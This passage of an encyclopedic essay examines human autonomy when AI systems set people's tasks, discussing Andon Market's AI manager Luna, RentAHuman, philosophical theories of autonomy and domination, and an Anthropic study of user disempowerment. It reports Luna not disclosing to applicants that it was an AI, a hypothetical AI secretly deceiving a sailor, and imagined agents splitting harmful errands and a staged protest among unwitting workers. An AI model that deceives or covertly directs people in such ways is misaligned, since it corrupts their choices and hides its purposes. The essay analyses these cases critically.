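# Human autonomy and welfare when AI systems set people's tasks

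## How AI systems come to set people's tasks

An AI system sets a person's task when the system, rather than another human, decides what the person will do next. Software has done this in a limited way for years. Ride-hailing apps send drivers to passengers, and warehouse programs send pickers to shelves. This is called algorithmic management, in which software assigns, monitors or evaluates work in place of a human manager. In 2026, AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as email and a bank card, also began to choose whom to hire, what the job consisted of and (with a good deal of human help) when it ended. More capable systems could go further and design activities for people whose labour they do not need.

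### Ways of setting a task

A system can recommend a task, assign it, divide it into steps or invent it. These often occur together, but they take different decisions away from the person.

A system recommends a task if the person can ignore it without consequence, as a runner can ignore a ten-kilometre route proposed by an app. It assigns a task if refusing could affect the person's pay, hours or job, because the system or whoever is behind it controls them. A politely worded suggestion can still be an assignment, as when the manager who draws up the rota says, "You might want to check the stockroom."

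Dividing a task into steps affects who decides how the work is done. Someone who has to get a shop ready for opening decides what to unpack first and when the shelves look good enough. A system that sends the same person one instruction at a time takes over those decisions, and the worker may carry out a step without knowing what it is for. Workers can therefore have no say in how to do a job even when they are free to turn it down.

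An AI system invents a task when it supplies the goal itself, meaning that nobody would have wanted the task done otherwise. A dispatch program only assigns tasks, because the passenger already wants to get home and the program decides which driver will take them.

Tasks also differ in whom they serve. A rough test is to imagine that the result appeared overnight without anyone's effort. A shop manager who found the shelves already stocked would cancel the task, because the manager only needed stocked shelves. A teacher who found the pupils' sums already done would have to set new ones, because the point was for the pupils to work them out. Plenty of real work is a mixture, as when an apprentice's first table is both practice and a table. An AI system could set tasks of either sort, but nearly everything that AI agents asked of people in 2026 was, at least on its face, work whose result somebody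 wanted.

### Andon Market

Luna, an AI agent built on Anthropic's model Claude, manages Andon Market, a small gift shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to run the shop and manage its employees. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders think AI-run shops are coming regardless and want to measure how much autonomy an agent can responsibly have. They do not want to build a chain.

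Luna hired the shop's staff by posting the jobs on Indeed and interviewing applicants by phone, and it offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. It did not always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked, on the grounds that doing so would put good candidates off. After the shop opened in April 2026, Luna gave staff their instructions over Slack, a workplace messaging service. These included tasks, requests for photographs of the shop and changes to shifts, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna lists employee schedule changes among the decisions it made that week without a human approving them first. The day after the opening, it lost the rota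 and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in.

Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company handle the worker's pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's assurance that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone, which the company qualified with "For now."

On 14 August Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee, the first case the company knew of in which an AI boss had fired a human. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, not absent. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the company's post, which describes the worker as reporting late, and NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reproduces the announcement, which gives "repeated lateness" as the reason. Lateness mattered in a shop this small. One Sunday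 the worker was on shift alone and opened 68 minutes late.

Humans did much to steer Luna toward recommending a dismissal. Luna had written a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could bring a formal written warning, and further lateness could bring reduced hours or dismissal. The handbook then dropped out of Luna's memory, and for weeks Luna excused each late arrival, once telling the worker not to rush because the first hour was always quiet. Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to run "a deep memory search" for the handbook and asked it, in a fairly leading way, to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human* quotes conversation logs in which Luna still suggested only a documented verbal warning, since no earlier formal step was on file, and offered to go further if the humans saw cause. Luna recommended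 parting ways only after Andon Labs replied that formal conversations with the worker had already taken place. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Accounts of the firing disagree on some points. The Next Web reports that Luna issued progressive warnings for months beforehand. That is hard to reconcile with Luna's remark that there was no formal step on file, and the logs seem to be the better evidence. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, says that Luna informed the worker, but Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) says that Luna advised having a human do so in conversation.

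Andon Labs also replayed the scenario with other models and reported that the most advanced ones would have made the same decision, while weaker ones hesitated more. If the replays contained the same hints, they tested whether a model would go along with a dismissal, not whether it would initiate one. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said that a human manager would have fired this person much earlier. So in the one known case, the AI was more lenient than its owners, who pushed for the dismissal. Petersson worries about later models, which he thinks developers are training to pursue goals more ruthlessly.

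A part-timer who had been there since the opening told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and that his boss was "a damn near non-entity". The firing had not unsettled him. He was more bothered that Luna couldn't make the shop profitable. A clerk interviewed by IEEE Spectrum (perhaps the same man, given how few staff there are) said it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI just had a checklist. He doesn't always obey when Luna sends him to the back of the shop, since that would leave nobody watching the front. Some orders are mistaken. Luna keeps asking him to pick up a stray coaster that is really an electrical cover, which it misread from photographs of the floor. He still calls Luna a "decent manager" and likes its flexibility over time off. But Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) excerpts that interview alongside an SFGate visit in which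 the clerk could not sell the reporter a can of soda. The reporter had to pick up a telephone and buy it from Luna.

One or two contented workers are weak evidence about AI bosses in general, and these two were unusually lucky. Their pay was guaranteed, customers were scarce, and the owners could absorb the losses, with the shop's balance down to $61,186 after five months, according to NDTV. Their manager, Luna, was easy to ignore because it was so often wrong. Working for a manager that noticed everything would be different, since Luna could be sharp when it did notice something. After the employee it later dismissed messaged that they were stepping out mid-shift, Luna ordered them in capitals to stop, then checked the front-door camera and logged the empty shop as a performance issue.

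### RentAHuman

AI agents have less control over people on RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents hire humans for things that software can't do. Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched it on 1 February 2026. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes how it works. People list their location, skills and hourly rate. A developer connects an agent to the site, and the agent searches the directory, then either messages one person or posts a "bounty", a paid task with instructions, for which people apply. The site holds the payment during the work and releases it once the agent accepts the worker's proof, usually a photograph with a time or location stamp.

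Early tasks included picking up a registered package from a post office. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* also lists an offer of $100 to stand in a crowded spot with a sign saying that an AI had paid for it, and one of $5 for photographs of things that an AI would find "fascinating or confusing". Somebody needed the package picked up. The sign is advertising, and the photographs look more like an invented task.

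The site reports far more sign-ups than jobs. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* queried its public listings on 20 February, when the site claimed 539,000 registered workers, and found 303 open bounties. That is one for roughly every 1,800 registered people, though a single bounty can have places for several. The homepage advertised 12,049 bounties at the time, which the study explains as the total number of worker places across all bounties the site had ever carried. Becher reports that by March the site had more than 590,000 registrations and 11,300 "active" bounties, a number that may well have the same flaw. Tani's count of completed jobs was about 5,500, or one for every hundred or so people who had signed up. In early December, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertised more than 787,000 profiles and gave no count of paid jobs.

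Reporters who looked for work on RentAHuman found little. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes how a journalist who had previously worked grocery-store pop-ups and sold his plasma earned nothing on the site. Becher's summary of the same test adds that the journalist heard nothing from agents even after cutting his rate to $5 an hour. Futurism's *Liberation Day* follows a man who did get a job, a $270 commission to set a lobster free, but who said after filming its return to the ocean floor that he had not been paid. The people behind the bot that hired him said they had sent the money and that the site "barely works for human users".

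It is unclear whether agents are really doing the hiring. The lobster job was not strictly automated, and the Wired reporter whose test Becher describes found human founders micromanaging supposedly autonomous bots to promote their start-ups. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) audited 981 listings on 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman, and notes that the platform labels only some requester accounts as agents or bots. The paper mainly examines the proof that listings demand. A worker may have to reveal an identity or a location, post from a personal account, or supply evidence again at a later check, and the posted price doesn't show any of this. The audit covered only what the listings ask for, so it can't show how often workers supplied the proof.

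The founders' account is much more optimistic. On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, Liteplo claims 500,000 users and $20,000 of monthly recurring revenue within two weeks, and the company says that AI will increase demand for human work. Recurring revenue usually means subscriptions. The only subscription Becher mentions is a $9.99 monthly fee for verified accounts, with no flat fee for those hiring, so some of the revenue may have come from people looking for work.

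Unlike Luna's staff, people on RentAHuman can turn down any task without losing a job, but they have no guaranteed pay and no guarantee of another task.

### If nothing needed doing

Andon Market and RentAHuman both have work for people because software has no body. Petersson told Time, in a remark repeated by NDTV, that AIs will be "bottlenecked by physical labour". Good enough robots would remove that bottleneck. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "post-instrumental condition", in which no practical purpose requires human effort. This goes well beyond unemployment, since people without jobs still exercise to stay healthy, study to understand things and tidy the house because somebody has to. In the post-instrumental condition, technology would achieve each of those results at least as well without the effort, so people would have no practical reason to make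 it. They might still do things for enjoyment, or take up what Bostrom calls an artificial purpose, one created to give someone something to strive for. Bostrom offers this as a thought experiment, not as a dated forecast. It is useful for considering what makes work worth having apart from its output.

AI in late 2026 is well short of this, though the gap has narrowed quickly in some fields. The strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. They are less reliable at running an ordinary business for months, and most physical work still needs people.

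### Three cases and four terms

Three cases cover the ground between Luna's shop floor and Bostrom's imagined world.

In the shop case, an AI manager tells an employee to do useful physical work that it can't do itself. For example, a clerk unpacks a delivery that would otherwise stay unopened. Andon Market is a real but rather disorganized shop of this kind.

In the research case, an AI chooses problems for a human researcher and adjusts their size, although it could solve them faster itself. For example, it might give a mathematician a lemma, a small result used to prove a larger one, that will take her three weeks but would take the AI a few hours. The result may be useful to other people, but producing it does not depend on her labour.

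In the challenge case, an AI that needs nothing from a person designs a demanding activity for that person's benefit, either openly or secretly. For example, a man spends a year restoring a boat and learning to sail it so that he can carry medicine to an island clinic. In the open version, he knows that the AI devised the voyage for him and that the clinic already has enough medicine. In the secret version, he believes that patients need the medicine.

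Four terms help describe how these people's situations differ. Personal autonomy is governing one's life by one's own aims and reasons. Real influence is how much outcomes would change if the person chose or tried differently. The clerk has some influence over the boxes, and the mathematician has much less over whether anyone ever proves the lemma. The sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling what happens, and it need not match real influence. The sailor in the secret version may feel it strongly as he comes into harbour, though the clinic's supplies never depended on him. Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. It is an open question whether the sailor's life goes any worse because he was wrong about the medicine.

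## Personal autonomy when someone else sets the task

A person who does what an AI manager tells her still has to decide to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), anyone who acts relies on her own judgment, even if she judges only that she should follow someone else's command. Even an addict reaching for a drug governs herself in this minimal sense. Philosophers who write about autonomy are interested in a more demanding kind. After fifty years, they still disagree about which influences leave a decision the person's own and which don't.

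Most recent writers on autonomy let people take direction, provided they act for reasons of their own. Kant told his readers to use their own understanding "without direction from another" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*), which might seem to conflict with following a work rota, but he was writing about moral and intellectual independence. Autonomy in a single task is also different from autonomy in a whole life. A clerk might unpack one delivery autonomously and still have a job that leaves almost no room for her own aims.

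### Endorsing what one does

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin started the modern debate in the 1970s by observing that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Roughly, Frankfurt and Dworkin counted an action as autonomous if the person endorses, at this higher level, the desire that leads her to act. By this test, an addict who takes a drug acts autonomously only if he doesn't object to his addiction. Gary Watson replaced the higher-level desire with the person's judgments about what is worth doing, and Michael Bratman replaced it with her long-term plans. Both kept Frankfurt's basic idea that an act isn't fully a person's own if she disowns it while doing it.

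The clerk in the shop case probably does not want to unpack boxes for its own sake. She wants her wages, or perhaps she likes a tidy shop. If she is content on reflection to act on that motive, she unpacks the boxes autonomously even though the AI chose the job. She would not be acting autonomously if she stayed only out of a fear that she despises in herself. The mathematician should easily count as autonomous if she is happy to be working on her lemma. The sailor is autonomous in both versions of his case, because he endorses the voyage wholeheartedly and his endorsement is just as real when the AI has misled him about the medicine.

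That result is awkward, and critics found another problem. If a desire needs backing from a higher desire, the higher one presumably needs backing too, and so on without end. Frankfurt replied that the series stops when a person commits herself without reservation and sees no reason to go on deliberating. This seems right for many decisions, but people also stop deliberating for bad reasons, as a worker may do when the next instruction arrives.

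### How the person came to want it

Alfred Mele's story of Ann and Beth shows why present endorsement may not be enough for autonomy. *The Parallel Manipulation Argument* retells Matt King's adaptation of it. Ann is a philosopher who works tirelessly at her teaching and research. Beth is just as talented but finds other pursuits more fulfilling, and does only as much academic work as she must. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he has psychologists identify the hierarchy of values that makes Ann so industrious, and neuroscientists secretly implant it in Beth. Afterwards Beth throws herself into her work and approves of doing so, just as Ann does.

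Most people who hear the story think that Ann governs herself and that Beth, at least at first, does not, even though their present desires and values match. Mele concluded that the history of a person's motives matters to whether that person is autonomous. The dean's team bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mind, so she had no chance to examine the new values before they took hold.

Careful thought afterwards doesn't obviously fix this. In *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (Cyr 2019), Beth is a student whose professor has failed to persuade her to study all the time. After she is secretly brainwashed, she is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. She weighs the reasons on both sides and stays home. Her reasoning works normally, but it relies on values that the professor chose for her.

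John Christman defined autonomy partly by how a person came to have her desires. Roughly, a desire is her own if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it with her powers of reflection intact. Beth would surely have resisted. The test works less well in mixed cases. Suppose a man's parents bullied him into practising the piano, and he still resents how they did it but loves to play. He rejects the process, but it would be odd to say that his playing isn't autonomous.

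Frankfurt was not persuaded by stories like Beth's, because nobody chooses the circumstances that first shape them. Incompatibilists go further, since they think no one governs herself if outside causes fully determine what she does. Derk Pereboom, for example, holds that the brainwashing only makes obvious a lack of control that would affect Ann as well. The incompatibilist view may be right as metaphysics, but it is little help in deciding how an AI system should treat people, because it gives no reason to prefer honest persuasion to brain surgery.

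In the research case, how a person acquired her motives could matter a great deal. An AI that has picked a mathematician's problems for ten years may have changed her taste in mathematics, perhaps drawing her away from geometry because she finishes other problems faster. Human supervisors often shape their students' tastes too, and most students don't object when they look back. The AI's influence could be just as innocent, depending on whether she could see it happening and push back, and whether she would feel used if she knew the full history.

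The secret voyage is harder to classify. The sailor already cared about sick people before the AI was involved, but the AI gave him a false belief about what the clinic needed. A test of where his desires came from could therefore miss the problem. Some philosophers, including Susan Wolf, instead require that an autonomous person be able to respond to the reasons there really are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, as one rationale, that someone who authorizes an act under a mistaken description has, in a sense, not authorized what she is doing. The sailor, for example, agreed to carry medicine that patients were waiting for, but he is carrying a surplus.

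But ordinary mistakes have the same effect. A sailor who misread the clinic's letter would also be carrying a surplus, and few would say that anyone had taken control of his life. The challenge case differs because an AI arranged the mistake to get him to sea.

### Options and independence

Joseph Raz made that difference part of his definition of autonomy. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he held that an autonomous life requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation by others. He used two imaginary people to explain what he meant by adequate options.

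Raz describes two people. One is a man who has fallen into a pit and will spend the rest of his life there. He has enough food and isn't in pain. He can choose whether to eat now or a little later, and whether to scratch his ear, but he has no important choices. The other is a woman who shares a small desert island with a fierce animal that hunts her constantly. Her choices are all important, since a wrong one could kill her, but escaping takes all her strength and ingenuity, and she can never think about anything else. Raz judged that neither has an autonomous life. People need both small and large choices to be autonomous, and not all the large ones can be about staying alive.

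Step-by-step instructions can leave the clerk, like the man in the pit, with only trivial choices, such as which flap of the box to open first. But Raz was concerned with whole lives, and the job is only part of hers. How badly it affects her autonomy depends on what else she can do, including whether she could find other work. Someone who can pay the rent only by accepting whatever an app offers next is more like the woman on the island.

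The island also bears on the challenge case. An activity can stretch a person's abilities to the limit and still leave him with no say over his life, so an AI that designed a gripping ordeal would not thereby have given anyone autonomy. In the open version Raz would want to know whether the sailor can turn back, and whether he had other decent ways to spend the year. If so, there is little to object to. The secret version fails outright. Raz observed that a manipulator can leave all of a person's options in place and still corrupt the way he chooses among them. That the AI meant well makes no difference to this. (Power over someone that its holder never uses is a separate complaint, which philosophers call domination.)

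### Self-trust and other people

Feminist critics, including the psychologist Carol Gilligan, objected that the usual picture of autonomy treats growing up as separating from others. Philosophers who accept part of this criticism defend relational accounts, on which people become and stay autonomous through their relationships. Paul Benson, Catriona Mackenzie and others emphasize self-respect and self-trust. If other people have taught a woman that her opinion is worthless, her approval of their orders is weak evidence that she is autonomous, because she has hardly formed a view of her own. Taking direction is not a problem in itself, since an apprentice who follows instructions all day may gain confidence from it.

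This worry fits the research case better than the other accounts do. Nobody has deceived or threatened the mathematician, and she likes her work. But she knows how much faster the AI is. If it also answers each problem she suggests with a better one, she might reasonably stop suggesting them, and after a few years she might not trust herself to judge what is worth working on. Whether an AI counts as another agent matters little here, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, experiences that involve nobody else can also undermine self-trust.

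The clerk at Andon Market does not seem to be in this danger, because Luna's mistaken orders keep showing him that his own judgment is good. He would have fewer chances to see this under a manager that was nearly always right.

These philosophers can all accept that people can do assigned tasks autonomously. Frankfurt and Dworkin require only that the person, on reflection, endorses her reason for doing the task. Christman and Mele would add that she came by that reason in a way she could have examined and resisted. Raz also requires that she has worthwhile alternatives and that nobody forced or tricked her into the task. Relational theorists require that she trusts her own judgment enough that she could have refused. The clerk and the sailor in the open version can meet all of these conditions, and so can the mathematician if she keeps her self-trust. The sailor on the secret voyage clearly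 counts as autonomous only if endorsement is enough, which is a good reason to think that autonomy requires more than endorsement.

### Schwartz on jobs without decisions

A clerk could meet those conditions each morning and still be worse at running her own life after twenty years of carrying out instructions. Adina Schwartz (1982) argued in *Meaningful Work* that routine jobs do this to people, and that a just society would not have them. She begins with Adam Smith's pin factory, where one man draws out the wire, another straightens it, a third cuts it, and so on through eighteen operations. Her modern examples are assembly-line work, keypunching and running an automated checkout. In these jobs, other people decide both what the worker is to achieve and how, down to the order of the steps, the pace and the movements of the body.

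Her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A just society respects all its members as autonomous agents.
2. To be autonomous is to form aims, choose means to them, and adjust both in the light of experience, and to do so across one's life as a whole.
3. Routine jobs give people almost no opportunity to do this at work.
4. People who spend years in such jobs become less able, and less inclined, to do it in the rest of their lives.
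5. So a society that respects its members' autonomy must see to it that nobody has to work in such a job.

Schwartz wanted firms to stop dividing employees into those who plan and those who carry out the plans, and she wanted government to bring this change about. By her standard, a clerk who follows one prompt after another has the wrong kind of job, even if the clerk is cheerful and well paid, and whether the prompts come from a foreman or from software.

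Her second premise is contestable. A person might set the course of their life by choosing their job, their friends and what they do on Sundays, yet decide nothing at work. If that is enough for an autonomous life, the third premise alone does not threaten autonomy, and the argument depends on the claim that the working day undermines autonomy in the rest of life.

Beate Roessler defended a later version of the argument, in an article also called *Meaningful Work* (2012), against liberals who treat interesting work as one preference among many. She replied that work is unlike a hobby because most adults can't opt out of it, and because a job that fills so much of a person's time also shapes what she can do and what she comes to want. This strengthens Schwartz's argument about the person who decides nothing at work, but it too relies on jobs having lasting effects on the people who do them.

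### Do simple jobs change people?

Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler, sociologists at the US National Institute of Mental Health, produced the best-known evidence. They interviewed 3,101 employed men across the United States in 1964 and interviewed 687 of them again ten years later. They used detailed questions about each man's work to estimate its "substantive complexity", meaning how much thought and independent judgment it required. They also measured his intellectual flexibility, partly with small practical problems, such as saying what he would want to know before choosing between two sites for a hamburger stand.

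Men in complex jobs were more flexible thinkers, partly because flexible thinkers get complex jobs. In their 1978 paper, Kohn and Schooler used a second round of interviews to estimate the influence in each direction. They found that flexible men moved into more complex work over the following decade, and that the complexity of a man's current job also affected how flexibly he thought. The effect of the job was about a quarter as large as the effect of his own flexibility ten years earlier. Later research by the same group found similar patterns among employed women and in Poland and Japan, and a follow-up in the 1990s found that the effect was larger for older workers.

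So the evidence partly supports Schwartz's fourth premise, but less strongly than her argument requires. A job had a quarter as much influence as a man's earlier abilities, which is a large effect but falls far short of ruining anyone's capacity to plan. The estimate also depends on the assumptions of a statistical model, because nobody assigned the men to jobs at random. And skill at reasoning about hamburger stands is different from the ability to run one's own life. A 1982 paper by Kohn and Schooler is more relevant, because it linked work that allows little self-direction to a less self-directed outlook in general.

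The studies also suggest that the mathematician and the closely instructed clerk face different risks. The mathematician doesn't choose her problems, but solving them takes plenty of thought and judgment, so her work is complex in Kohn and Schooler's sense. The only thing she might lose is the habit of deciding what to work on, which their measure would probably not detect. An AI that chose the clerk's goals but let her work out the methods would be better for her mind than one that dictated every step.

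### Two replies to Schwartz

Many people take routine jobs knowing what the work will be like. Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that workers who want more meaningful work can get it by accepting lower pay where such work is less productive, and that many evidently prefer the money. Someone may also like an undemanding job because it leaves her with energy to sing in a choir or care for a sick parent. If respecting autonomy means respecting choices like these, a ban on routine jobs seems to disrespect it.

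This is a good argument against a ban, but it doesn't address the empirical premise, because people can freely choose something that makes them worse at choosing. Some people also choose more freely than others. A student who takes a warehouse job for the summer has the sort of options Raz had in mind, but a parent in a town with one employer does not.

Richard Arneson raised a different objection in 1987. If the state insists on work full of planning and decisions, it favours one idea of a good life over others, and liberals generally think the state should leave such rankings to individuals. Schwartz can answer that people need the ability to form and revise plans whatever way of life they prefer. A monk and a stockbroker both need it to choose their lives and to leave them. That seems right, but it only justifies making sure that people keep the ability. Shorter hours might do that, or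 a right to move between jobs, or a rule that nobody does only routine work. Since Kohn and Schooler found only modest effects, the case for giving everyone a real alternative to routine work looks much stronger than the case for abolishing it.

### Knowing what the task is for

A worker may have interesting duties and a decent choice of jobs and still not know why she does what she does. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that this is a loss of freedom in its own right. In *Freedom at Work* (2022), she imagines a society that a trustworthy oracle has declared perfectly just. A vast algorithmic system runs it in ways nobody can understand. Vredenburgh expects many readers to feel that something is still wrong with this society, even though it is just.

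Vredenburgh's explanation draws on Hegel. People can't help taking some stance toward the institutions they live in, from wholehearted support to outright opposition, which she calls a practical orientation. She argues that having a stance that fits the facts, and having reached it by understanding them, is a kind of freedom, even when the facts are bad. If a supposed friend is only using someone, it is better for the person being used to know and adjust than to stay happily deceived.

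Knowing the reasons also helps people do their jobs, because no set of instructions covers everything. Suppose an AI manager tells a clerk to keep the shop door propped open, and it starts to pour. If the point was to attract customers, she should probably leave it open, but if it was to let out the smell of paint, she can shut it for an hour. If she doesn't know the reason, she can only obey or guess. Andon Market's clerk could refuse to leave the front of the shop because he knew why somebody had to be there.

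Vredenburgh thinks workers usually need to understand a system's purpose and the general rules it follows, which they can do without reading its code. She is more worried about work that platforms split into tiny tasks. In an example she takes from Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's research on platform labour, Ayesha, a gig worker in Hyderabad, judges whether two photographs show the same Uber driver before and after he shaved off his beard. People who label images may not know that they are building a database, let alone what it is for. Often they have no manager or colleagues to ask.

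She makes two concessions that limit the argument. Employers owe workers access to explanations, but they can't be obliged to make everyone understand them. And an explanation won't make a job worth identifying with if the job has an objectionable purpose or no purpose. If an AI set people pointless tasks, being candid about that wouldn't give them anything to affirm.

In *The Shadow Boss* (2026), Lik-Hang Lee, an engineer at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, imagines how AI agents might direct workers through smart glasses if work were divided as finely as possible. These agents have three defining features: they break jobs into single physical movements, often hide the context on the grounds that this reduces workers' mental load, and track workers' locations so that they can call on them at any moment. In one scenario, a man walking down the street sees an offer of $2.10 to pick up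 a package, carry it 200 metres north and leave it on a bench. The offer doesn't name the sender or the recipient. He does several of these tasks in a day without ever learning what they are part of.

In a more sinister scenario, an agent pays thousands of people $100 each to stand in a certain place for two hours in a blue shirt, then presents them to the news as a spontaneous demonstration. Some of them oppose the cause. In another, three workers each run an errand that looks innocent by itself: one buys bleach, another buys ammonia, and a third moves a box from a dumpster to the boot of a car.

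Lee made up these people and their scenarios, drawing on RentAHuman's published features, existing smart-glasses technology and earlier research on gig work. He presents the scenarios as provocations rather than predictions, so they can't show how common such work is or will be, but they do show why consent to each step is not enough. The people in blue shirts freely agreed to stand there, but they would still object if they knew how the agent had used them, much as the sailor might on learning about the medicine.

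Lee says that workers have a "right to context", a right to know who wants a task done, why, and to what end. One of his proposals, summarized in El Español's *El 'shadow boss'*, is a visual signal in the glasses that shows whether an instruction comes from a human, a preset program or an autonomous agent. That would tell the man with the package who or what is giving the orders. To have the freedom that Vredenburgh describes, he would also need to know, or at least be able to find out, what is in the package and who is waiting for it.

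### People who ask an AI to decide

Users of chatbots sometimes ask for instructions, whereas workers usually receive them without asking. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and academic colleagues, examined what people delegate to Anthropic's model Claude. It covered 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, using software that groups and summarizes chats so that researchers don't read them individually.

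On one definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgments are not really hers, or her actions don't fit her values. This definition combines parts of several accounts of autonomy. The requirement that beliefs be true resembles Wolf's, and the requirement that actions fit a person's values is close to Watson's.

A transcript seldom reveals what somebody's values are, so the researchers measured potential instead, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. A small model first filtered out chats where the question hardly arises, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest on a scale from none to severe. A user who occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on a moral question counts as mild. One who says that she trusts only Claude's ethical guidance counts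 as severe. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its own summary of the study:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The averages combine topics with very different rates. About 40% of the conversations concerned software, where the problem almost never occurs. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% reached the moderate or severe level for at least one of the three, according to the paper, though a chart in Anthropic's summary shows a figure closer to 9.5%. Typically the user asked what to do or say, and Claude judged a partner's character or wrote a message ready to send. Some users came back dozens of times to ask what to say next to someone they were courting.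 Users asked for these answers and rarely argued with them, and Claude seldom pushed them into it.

The rates for severe cases are the least certain. When the researchers checked the model's grades against human labels, over 95% were within one step of the human's. That is a wide margin on a four-step scale, because it includes conversations that the model graded severe and a person graded moderate. Moderate cases of handing over actions are about fifty times as common as severe ones, so misgrading a few of them as severe would change the severe rate considerably. A safer conclusion is that roughly 1% of conversations involve handing over important personal decisions, and that extreme cases are rare.

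There was less evidence of actual harm. In 0.018% of conversations, users showed signs of having acted against their own values on Claude's advice, for example by sending a message it had written and immediately regretting it. Some of these users said "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their intuition. The researchers found no clear cases of users adopting value judgments that weren't their own. But they could detect such harm only if the user returned to the same conversation and mentioned it, so the true numbers are probably higher.

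User ratings pose a problem for defining autonomy by endorsement. Among the conversations users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that the user had acted on Claude's script or adopted its moral verdict, but users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them stayed satisfied. Users who rate conversations may not be typical, but the pattern suggests that approval at the time is poor evidence of what a person would endorse after living with the result. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though Anthropic can't say whether Claude, its users or their rating habits had changed.

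Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as a harm in itself. Children defer to parents, and adults sometimes choose to put themselves under someone's authority. They also don't count every lost skill as a loss of power. A sailor who forgets how to steer by the stars because he has GPS hasn't lost power in their sense, as long as he can still see his situation accurately and act on what he cares about. Schwartz would accept this about navigation, but she wanted to protect the skills of forming aims and revising plans, and it is hard to see how anyone could act on their own values for long without them. Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations one at a time, so their study can't show whether people who ask Claude every day what to do become worse at deciding without it.

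## Freedom under a benevolent but more powerful AI

An AI could leave a person's aims and judgment alone and still be able to overrule her at any time. Accounts of autonomy mostly concern how she came to want what she wants and what others have done to her, so they tend to leave out power that nobody has used. Philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the US Republican Party) think such power makes her unfree even if it is never used.

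### Domination without interference

Philip Pettit, who has done most to revive this tradition, calls the condition domination. By the definition in his *Republicanism* (1997), one party dominates another to the extent that it

1. has the power to interfere with the other,
2. can use that power arbitrarily, and
3. can use it on at least some of the choices open to the other.

In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) retells the standard example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. On the view Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, people are free as long as nobody obstructs them, so this slave would count as free. Pettit thinks that can't be right, because the master could change his mind at any moment. A sensible slave will therefore watch his master's moods and try to please him, so the master gets his way without giving an order.

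"Arbitrary" here means roughly "with impunity and at will", the wording in an earlier version of the definition, rather than random or unreasonable. In 1997 Pettit called interference arbitrary if someone can choose it at their pleasure and nothing forces them to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. He later said more simply that interference is arbitrary when the person subjected to it does not control it. A tax office interferes with everyone, but it doesn't dominate taxpayers if they can challenge the bill in court and vote out the government. A friend who locks up an alcoholic's drink at the alcoholic's request also interferes, but on terms the alcoholic set.

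Domination also comes in degrees. A boss may control a clerk's shifts completely and have no say in where she lives.

Defenders of negative liberty, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that they can explain what is wrong with most masters. A master who might interfere makes it less likely that the slave can do as he wants, which already reduces his negative liberty. The two sides disagree about a master who is certain to stay kind. No real master is certain to stay kind, but some people hope to build an AI that is.

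### The pets of kind owners

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that once computers got control, people would survive at their sufferance and might, with luck, become their pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, objects to the lucky outcome. Much writing about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every field, asks how to make sure that it stays friendly. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argues that a friendly one would still take away people's freedom. His argument comes to this, in a version adapted from Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*:

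1. We should want to be free.
2. If we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us, whether or not it ever does so.
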